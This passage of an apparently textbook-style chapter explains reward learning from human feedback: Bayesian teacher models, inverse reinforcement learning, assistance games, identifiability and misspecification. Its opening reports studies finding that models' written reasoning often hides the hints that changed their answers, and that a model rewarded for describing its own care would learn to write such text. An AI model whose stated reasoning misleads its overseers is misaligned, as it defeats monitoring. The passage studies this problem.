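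A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even if nobody trains against it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the right answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

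Seeing the process therefore helps most when the judge can check what she sees. If the machine marks the sentence in the article that supports each claim, the editor can read that sentence and decide whether it does, and a false reference will count against the summary. But she can't check a paragraph about how carefully the machine read the article, and if she rates summaries higher for including one, the machine will learn to write such paragraphs.

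## Inferring what the teacher wants

The editor's hurried picks trained the reward model to score confidence highly, and a policy trained against it would write confident summaries. Preference inference can instead treat each of the same picks as evidence of what she wants. The strength of that evidence depends on how she made the pick.

### From choices to beliefs

Suppose the learner starts with several candidate reward functions and gives each a *prior* probability $P(r)$. When the teacher chooses option $y$ from a set of options $\mathcal{Y}$, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities:

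$$P(r \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(y \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

The result is the *posterior*. A candidate gains probability if it made her choice more likely than the other candidates did. To calculate $P(y \mid r)$, the chance that she would choose $y$ if $r$ were what she wanted, the learner needs a teacher model. In the standard one, that chance grows exponentially with the option's value:

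$$P(y \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{\beta r(y')}}$$

The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ describes how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ we can learn nothing about her preferences from her choices, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity her chance of error approaches zero. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the choice model is Bradley-Terry. Raising $\beta$ to 3 then has the same effect as tripling the difference between the two options' scores.

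Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by its entropy. If we know only that a teacher's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount, the exponential rule has the highest entropy of all the choice rules that fit, so it assumes the least about her beyond that. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. The model sensibly makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but it can't represent a consistent bias.

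### Three picks by the editor

Suppose the editor wants either accuracy ($r = a$) or confidence ($r = c$), each with a prior of 50%, and $\beta = 4$. On the first of her three picks, she chooses a summary with $a = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$ over one with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.4$. The probability of this choice is $\sigma(4 \times (0.6 - 0.9)) \approx 0.23$ if she wants accuracy and $\sigma(4 \times (0.9 - 0.4)) \approx 0.88$ if she wants confidence. The posterior for accuracy is therefore $0.23 / (0.23 + 0.88) \approx 21\%$.

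| Pick | Chosen $(a, c)$ | Rejected $(a, c)$ | Chance if she wants accuracy | Chance if she wants confidence | Posterior for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.4) | 23% | 88% | 21% |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.7) | 83% | 31% | 41% |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.8) | 83% | 12% | 83% |

The posterior depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the three picks raise it only to 59%. With $\beta = 20$, the first pick cuts it to 0.2%, and the third raises it above 99.9%.

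A better teacher model would also account for the editor's haste. Suppose the learner knows she was rushed on the first pick, and that when rushed she picks the more confident summary regardless of what she wants. Both candidates then predict the first pick equally well, so that pick leaves the posterior at 50%. The other two picks raise it to 73% and then 95%.

### Four ways to infer a reward from demonstrations

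Inverse reinforcement learning began without probabilities. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the expert acts optimally and finds every reward function that would make her behaviour optimal. Let $a^*$ be her action in state $s$, and let $V(s')$ be the total reward she can expect from state $s'$ onwards. The condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in a few lines, is

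$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\,V(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

In words, each of her actions must lead to a future at least as good as any alternative would. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because then every action is equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among rewards. They looked for rewards that make the expert's action better than the second-best one by as much as possible, and they favoured small, simple rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* shows one of their reward functions, in which only one state has a nonzero reward.

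Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner can do as well as the expert without identifying her reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For a driver, the features might record whether the car is in the middle lane or too close to the car in front. A policy's value then depends only on its expected feature totals:

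$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Suppose the expert's totals are 90 for the middle lane and 2 for driving too close, and the learner's are 88 and 3. The learner's value is then within 2 points of the expert's for any two weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

The algorithm finds such a policy by repeating two steps. First it looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Then it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is small enough, and Abbeel and Ng prove that this happens after a limited number of rounds. This form of inverse reinforcement learning is close to imitation, except that the learner copies the expert's totals instead of her actions.

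Both methods return one answer where the evidence often supports several. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an expert keeps travelling around a loop. She may be after something at any of three places on it. They therefore compute a posterior over reward functions, with a teacher model in which the probability of each action grows exponentially with its long-term value:

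$$P(a \mid s, r) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s, a; r)}$$

Here $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$, and $Q^*$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The expert no longer has to be infallible. The prior can include what developers already know, for instance that most places in a maze give no reward and a few give a large one. Ng and Russell's method is the special case that picks the single most probable reward function when the expert is optimal, her whole policy is known and the prior favours rewards near zero.

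If the learner then has to act without learning more, its best policy is the one optimal for the *average* reward function under the posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. In tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's. The experts in these tests were simulated and behaved nearly optimally, which suits the method's model of the teacher.

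Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential rule to whole paths:

$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}$$

where $f(\xi)$ stands for the feature totals of path $\xi$. (This version is for worlds where actions have predictable results.) To fit the weights, the algorithm raises those on features that the expert's paths contain more of than the model predicts, and lowers the others. When it finishes, the totals match, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Many different distributions over paths would match them, and this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preference between paths that the totals don't call for.

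Modelling paths instead of single actions can change the predicted probability of each route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, but two of them share the first turn. A model that assigns probabilities to the actions at each junction gives the third route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. They described the over 300,000 road segments on their map by features such as speed limit, number of lanes and type of turn. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points.

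| Method | Average share of route predicted | Routes at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Reward with the widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice at each junction, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The method predicted routes clearly better than the assumption that drivers just take the fastest one, but only slightly better than the junction model. A driver who takes the motorway out of habit would produce the same records as one who likes it, so accurate predictions don't prove that the weights describe what drivers want.

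### New situations and better behaviour

Inferring a reward function takes more work than cloning, and the usual justification is that a reward function transfers. Ramachandran and Amir call it the most "succinct, robust and transferable" representation of a task, because the learner can compute a new policy when the environment changes. If a bridge closes, a policy cloned from taxi drivers may have been trained without recordings of the detour, but a learner with the drivers' reward weights and a map can plan one. Ziebart and colleagues rely on this transfer when they apply a single set of weights to trips with different destinations.

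An inferred reward could also let the learner do better than its teacher. After the editor's three picks, the average reward function is $0.83a + 0.17c$. It scores the careful summary from her first comparison at 0.82 and the confident one at 0.65, so the learner would now choose the careful summary, although she picked the confident one. Similarly, if a clumsy robot infers that Christiano's builder wants a standing tower, it can work slowly, even though she never does.

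Neither advantage is automatic. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the expert. To plan a detour, the learner needs a good model of the roads and a reward that includes whatever matters in the new situation. The learner also relies on its teacher model to distinguish the teacher's mistakes from her wishes. If that model is wrong, the learner might overrule the editor when she did want confidence.

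### Everything a teacher does is a choice

Demonstrations and comparisons are obvious kinds of evidence, but Jeon and colleagues extend the exponential model to other behaviour as well. They specify what else the person could have done and a *grounding*, which links each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The learner can then calculate how likely the person's act would be under each candidate reward function.

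| What the person does | What she could have done | What her options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two behaviours | Picked the other | The two behaviours |
| Gives a demonstration | Given any other demonstration | The behaviours themselves |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it in any other way | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
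| Gives an instruction | Given another instruction | All the behaviours that fit the words |
| Praises or scolds | The opposite | What the robot did, or what she had expected |

When someone switches off a robot, the robot can infer that the person would rather it stand still than do what it was about to do. The row on praise fits MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge a learner against what they expected of it.

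Considering what else the teacher could have said also prevents some silly readings of instructions. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. But if the teacher had wanted it to stay put, she would probably have said so, which makes it more likely that she wants it to go somewhere by a dry route.

The learner can also combine different kinds of feedback. If each act depends only on the reward function and not on the other acts, the learner multiplies their likelihoods, using a separate $\beta$ for each kind. It can then predict which kind of feedback it will learn most from. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

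Even the kind of feedback a teacher chooses can be informative. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, so the problem was probably too serious for a correction. However, she may just not have known how to correct it.

### A written reward as evidence

Developers can also treat a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its writer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she gives them suitable weights and never thinks about lava. The robot then meets lava and, following her reward literally, does not try to avoid it.

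Their teacher model assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward function $\tilde{w}$ if it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, $\tilde{M}$:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}\,]\big)$$

Here $w$ is what she really wants, and the average is over the paths $\xi$ that the robot would take in $\tilde{M}$ if it followed $\tilde{w}$. There was no lava in $\tilde{M}$, so every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour. Her written reward therefore gives no evidence about the weight she wants on lava, and the posterior keeps many possible values for that weight.

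The robot also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point, a shortcut across one square of lava saves two steps, and the weight on lava could be anywhere from −10 to 10, with an average of 0. A robot that uses the average reward gains 2 points by taking the shortcut, so it crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions. If one of them gives lava a weight of −10, the shortcut is worth −8 points and the robot goes around.

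In simulated worlds where lava covered 5% of the ground, robots that planned this way entered it much less often than robots that optimized the written reward literally. The method helped even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could misclassify it as a target.

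This caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it should ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead. They also assume that the written reward works fairly well in the environment the designer had in mind. The practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study often failed to write such a reward even for a tiny grid world, so $\beta$ should probably be lower than a confident engineer would choose.

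### Assistance games

So far the teacher acts and the learner draws conclusions. In an *assistance game*, the term now common for the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they act together while the learner is still uncertain. The robot starts with a prior over the reward parameters $\theta$, which only the human knows. In each state $s_t$ they choose actions $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$, and the best pair of policies maximises their shared reward:

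$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

Neither player needs a separate reason to teach or learn, because a better-informed robot earns more for both.

In the paper's main example, a person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. To her, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. With $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. If she did that, the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. Making one of each instead loses her 0.02, but a robot that takes this to mean she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

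She does best to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who wanted only the best immediate result would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Ordinary IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts like this person, but a good teacher would deviate from what she would do alone.

The researchers also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstration chosen to teach also visited other good areas, and the robot then performed better. The robot learned most when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately rational. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and less if it assumed perfect behaviour, because too many reward functions then predicted the same path. These tests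 show that teaching would help the robot, but they don't show how well people would teach, because no people took part.

The same reasoning can tell a learner when to ask a question. Suppose the machine can write either summary from the editor's first pick. If it knew what she wanted, it could earn 0.9 either way. After her second pick, its best guess earns 0.78 on average, so a truthful answer is worth 0.12. After the third it is worth 0.08, and if the machine also knows that the first pick was hurried, 0.03. If each question costs her the equivalent of 0.05, the machine should ask in the first two cases and get on with the job in the third. (An answer it can use for many later summaries is worth more.)

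Solving these games exactly is hard because the robot must plan for everything it might learn. The 2016 paper proved that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) then cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. Experiments on assistance games still stayed small for years, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer.

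### Building houses in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint but the assistant doesn't. They both gain one point for each block correctly placed or broken and lose one for each mistake.

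The researchers first needed a model of how people build. They recorded five people in 18 episodes, nine of them with an experienced player as the assistant, and compared eight models with the recordings. Simulated builders that only maximised reward were far too good to represent people. They finished the house in about ten minutes, by which time people had completed 80% of it. Models cloned from the recordings predicted single actions well, but their errors accumulated, and the best of them completed only 41% of the house. The researchers chose a hybrid in which the cloned model suggests humanlike actions and a planning search chooses among them. It completed 75%.

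Standard reinforcement learning failed to train a useful assistant. An uncertain assistant places many wrong blocks, so early in training it mostly learned to do nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action:

1. A neural network takes in everything that has happened and predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next.
2. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose the assistant's action.
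3. Training improves the predictions by comparing them with the true blueprint and the simulated person's real actions, and teaches the network to choose what the search would choose.

With the same cloned human model as a partner, the best assistant trained by standard reinforcement learning built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. AssistanceZero did as well with its search turned off after training, so extra computation during the game doesn't explain the difference.

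Laidlaw and colleagues then trained two imitators for comparison. One learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. They fine-tuned the other on the experienced player's recordings. All the assistants played with the hybrid human model.

| Assistant | Built by the assistant | Human model's place and break actions |
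|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also fine-tuned on a human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people also built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero responded well to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it could work out the right height and break the other extra blocks.

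This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. But the imitator had only about nine recorded episodes of human assistance to learn from, whereas AssistanceZero practised at length with the human model. There was also no comparison with full RLHF, because people would struggle to say whether a single step to the left is better than a step up. The assistant's practice also depended on thousands of correct blueprints, and developers have no such blueprint for a good summary. Since the players could only move, place and break blocks, the assistant never had to decide whether to ask a question in words.

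### Questions, edits and written principles

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the approach might apply to language models. The messages in a conversation would be the players' actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained on whole conversations would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, which training on single answers tends to discourage. It would also gain less from fooling the simulated user, because the judge checks its work against the real goal. But the judge could be wrong, and the simulated user, a teacher model, may not behave like a person.

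*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses part of this idea. It trains a language model with simulated users and rewards each reply according to how the rest of the conversation goes, so a question can earn reward by improving later answers. The model learns from experience when questions tend to help, rather than computing explicit probabilities for what the user might want, as the editor's machine does.

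Edits are a convenient source of evidence about what people want because people make them anyway. If the editor changes "the deal will close in March" to "the deal may close in March", Jeon and colleagues' approach would treat the new sentence as her choice over the old one. She may want less certainty everywhere or only about dates, and further edits can show which. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) has a language model describe in words the preference behind a user's edits, then adds descriptions from similar past tasks to the prompt for the next task. The experiments used simulated users, whose preferences the researchers had chosen.

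Comparisons can also yield written principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes principles that might explain people's choices between answers, and the method keeps those that best help a language model reproduce the choices. For the editor's comparisons, one such principle might be "choose the summary that sounds more certain". She could read it and object, as she could with a rubric. But the method selects principles by how well they reproduce her choices, so without a model of when she was hurried, it would have no basis for excluding this one.

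## Why the same behaviour fits many preferences

There are two ways to explain why the score $3a + 2c$ fits the editor's hurried comparisons. She may value accuracy and also like a confident tone. Or she may value only accuracy, with a score of $3a$, but overestimate it when the tone is confident. If each unit of $c$ raises her estimate of $a$ by two thirds, she chooses as if the score were $3(a + \tfrac{2}{3}c) = 3a + 2c$. Both explanations predict the same choices on every comparison she makes without checking, but they recommend different summaries. Here are their predictions for a careful summary with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$ and a confident one with $a = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$.

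| | She likes the tone | The tone misleads her |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants | $3a + 2c$ | $3a$ |
| Careful summary wins, unchecked | 38% | 38% |
| Careful summary wins, after a fact-check | 38% | 71% |
| Summary the machine should write | Confident | Careful |

Comparisons made after a fact-check separate the two explanations, because once she knows how accurate each summary is, tone can't mislead her about it. If the explanations start out equally likely and she picks the careful summary in 14 of 20 checked comparisons like this one, the odds become about 70 to 1 that the tone had misled her. Unchecked comparisons would have left the odds at 1 to 1, even if there had been a million of them.

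*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if a bias adds a fixed amount to each option's appeal, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the biased choices perfectly, and the fitted reward includes the bias. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the teacher was unbiased.

The editor's reward function is not *identifiable* from unchecked comparisons, meaning that even an unlimited number of them would not determine it. Her bias is only one possible reason.

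### Teachers who never make mistakes

Suppose Fido, the dog from the garden path, always walks straight into the house. He may want to be in the house. He may also enjoy every step towards it and dislike every step away from it. *Potential shaping* describes this kind of ambiguity. It gives each place $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for the end of the walk, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

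$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When we add up the discounted rewards along a route, $\Phi$ for each place in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The only $\Phi$ term left is $-\Phi$ for the starting place, which is the same for every route. Fido therefore ranks the routes as before, and nobody can tell from his walks which $\Phi$ is right.

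In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a teacher's preferences, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the teacher. In the table, a "noisy" teacher follows the exponential choice model.

| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
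|---|---|
| Actions of a perfect teacher | Everything except which actions are best |
| Actions of a noisy teacher | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting point, and rewards in situations nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Only rewards for impossible events |
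| Perfect comparisons of stretches of any length | At least the scale, and sometimes much more |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones because the error rate shows how strong a preference is. A perfect judge who wants accuracy always picks the more accurate summary, however small the difference. A noisy judge with $\beta = 4$ picks a summary with $a = 0.9$ over one with $a = 0.6$ 77% of the time, but over one with $a = 0.89$ only 51% of the time. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

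Much of this ambiguity is harmless if developers only want the best policy for the environment that the data came from. But the ambiguity left by perfect comparisons still matters when outcomes are uncertain. If we know only that a teacher prefers A to B and B to C, we can't tell whether she would choose B over an even chance of A or C.

The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. Suppose a driver is indifferent between a main road worth 0 and a shortcut that floods half the time. Her choices show that the shortcut is worth 0 on average, but she might value it at +10 when dry and −10 when flooded, or the other way round. If the city then drains the shortcut, it is better than the main road under the first reward function and worse under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's consequences change, such data may place no limits on the reward learned for that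 action. This weakens the argument that inferred rewards transfer to new situations, though the proof applies only if the reward can depend on where an action leads.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much of the reward a noisy teacher's actions leave undetermined when it depends only on the situation and the action. With 10 situations and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so her behaviour supplies only 3 independent numbers per situation, or 30 in total. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for the long-term value of each situation. A teacher may take an action because it is pleasant now or because it leads somewhere good, and her behaviour doesn't show which.

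It helps to watch two teachers who have the same reward function but differ in patience. Suppose an action brings $x$ now and $y$ one step later, when the task ends. If it is worth 5 in total to a teacher with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 3 to one with $\gamma = 0.5$, then

$$x + 0.9y = 5, \qquad x + 0.5y = 3$$

so $y = 5$ and $x = 0.5$. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount rates, or two sufficiently different environments, can determine the whole reward function up to a constant. A known deadline can also be enough, if the teacher's possible actions are varied enough, because she has less future to plan for as it approaches.

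These differences have to be large in practice. If the two discounts were 0.90 and 0.88, an error of 0.1 in the measured gap between the teachers would change $y$ by 5. It may also be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things.

### Preferences or mistakes

The results so far assume that developers know how the teacher's wants produce her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the link between wants and behaviour a *planner*, $p$, which turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all the teacher's skill and biases. The learner already knows what she would do in every situation and must work out $p$ and $R$.

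Any reward function is possible, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$ regardless. The usual remedy for this kind of problem is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

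- The teacher wants nothing, and behaves as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and does it.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always chooses what she hates most.

The proof compares every explanation with the policy itself. A program that describes a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction to produce the policy, namely "apply the planner to the reward". No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd explanation needs only the policy and another short instruction, such as "reward whatever this policy does". If $K$ is program length and $c$ is the length of the longest such instruction, then

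$$K(\text{absurd explanation}) \;\leq\; K(\pi) + c \;\leq\; K(p, R) + 2c$$

for every planner and reward function that fit the behaviour.

A sensible explanation of behaviour also has an opposite that is about as simple. The opposite reverses the reward function and pairs it with a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it is given. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. For the editor, the opposite explanation is that she wants inaccurate summaries but is systematically bad at choosing them. A machine that used this explanation would write the least accurate summaries it could.

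Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be only slightly longer, so the problem would remain.

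The theorem depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would first need to know which explanation is sensible. Taking running time into account doesn't make Occam's razor work either.

### How much help does the learner need?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preference inference is hopeless. They think a few *normative assumptions*, about what people tend to want and what counts as approximately rational, might be enough. In the editor's case, three would go a long way:

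- She gets what she wants more often than chance would allow.
- What she wants depends on the summaries, not on which one she happens to pick.
- Checking a summary changes what she knows about it, but not what she wants.

The fact-checks at the start of this section relied on the last assumption. Without it, a machine could infer that she likes confidence in unchecked summaries and accuracy in checked ones, which would fit all her comparisons. More comparisons can't justify the assumption, but few people would dispute it.

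So the theorem is a much smaller obstacle than it sounds for a task like hers, but it matters more where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments from 1974 in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

Even if the machine asks the editor what she wants, it needs a teacher model to interpret her answer, because the answer is more behaviour. In the discussion under *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) imagines someone who is threatened with a gun and told to say that she is maximally happy. Under a sensible teacher model her statement is a lie, but a machine that assumes she is perfectly rational will infer that she likes being threatened.

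People work out what others want every day, and they often agree on the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann reconcile this with the theorem by arguing that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. This is encouraging, because developers may be able to find out what those assumptions are and build them in.

Evidence about how a person decides could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been playing as if he has it, and she calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both preferences, even though they are opposites.

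If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we knew what the variables stood for. Nobody has a list of what the variables in a human brain stand for. We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, just as we can watch what the editor does after a fact-check, but we would again need assumptions to interpret her behaviour.

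### When the teacher model is wrong

Any assumptions that developers build in will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how wrong a teacher model can be before the learner infers the wrong reward function. Let $f(R)$ be the behaviour that the model predicts for a teacher who wants $R$, and $g(R)$ her real behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function $\hat{R}$ for which

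$$f(\hat{R}) = g(R)$$

The model tolerates the error if $\hat{R}$ always leads to the same conclusions as $R$. A strict standard requires the two to rank all policies in the same order, while a looser one requires only that they have the same best policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a model that would be good enough if it were correct tolerates an error only if $g(R) = f(t(R))$, where $t$ changes the reward function without affecting those conclusions. This means the real teacher, $g$, must behave just as the model, $f$, predicts a teacher with an equivalent reward function would.

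This test is quick to apply in some cases. If the machine assumes $\beta = 4$ and the editor's real $\beta$ is 2, it infers rewards half as large as hers, which rank everything in the same order. The wrong $\beta$ is therefore harmless in the long run, though it mattered when the machine had seen only three picks. If the tone misleads her, however, $t$ adds $2c$ to the reward. That changes the ranking, so the model doesn't tolerate the error.

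A model of a perfect teacher who takes every best action some of the time tolerates no error by the looser standard. Any change to the reward function that preserves the best policies also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so no different teacher can pass the test. The exponential model tolerates more error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises Skalse and Abate's result that the learner still finds the best policies if the real teacher takes the best actions most often. A misled editor doesn't meet this condition, because she picks the less accurate summary in our pair 62% of the time.

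Even very mild errors in the model can also cause large errors in the inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. For example, suppose a teacher presses the wrong key 1% of the time, whatever is at stake, and the learner's exponential model with $\beta = 1$ doesn't allow for such slips. She picks a disastrous option 1% of the time, so the learner infers that it is worse than the alternative by only $\log(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$, whether the true difference is 20 or 2,000. The model's predictions are wrong by about one percentage point, but the error in the reward has no limit. A learner that relies on this estimate to accept small risks of disaster could do great harm. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers corrects this particular mistake if the assumed rate is right.

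### Teachers who are trying to teach

A worst-case result doesn't show how much harm a wrong model does with real people. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied a common uncertainty about whether a person is just doing the task (*literal*) or choosing actions that will teach the robot (*pedagogic*).

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal now gives a two-thirds probability that the grass is forbidden, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of it.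 If the person is really literal and the grass is allowed, they will still take the pavement half the time, and the second robot will then be certain that the grass is forbidden when it isn't.

Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one is never the better mistake. Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff that person $H$ and robot $R$ share, with subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

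$$U(H_1, R_0) \;\geq\; U(H_0, R_0) \;\geq\; U(H_0, R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because a pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to help a literal robot. The second holds because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person.

They then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. People crossed a grid to reach a goal, and each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration. The robots had to infer which of the eight possible reward functions applied.

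As expected, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this was because people vary in how much they teach, but estimating how pedagogic each person was did not help.

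They also found that a model can predict people better and still infer their goals worse. In the editor's case, "she likes the tone" and "the tone misleads her" predict her unchecked picks equally well, so a small, irrelevant improvement to the wrong explanation would make it the better predictor. Developers who choose between teacher models by predictive accuracy alone may therefore choose the wrong one.

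### Learning the biases

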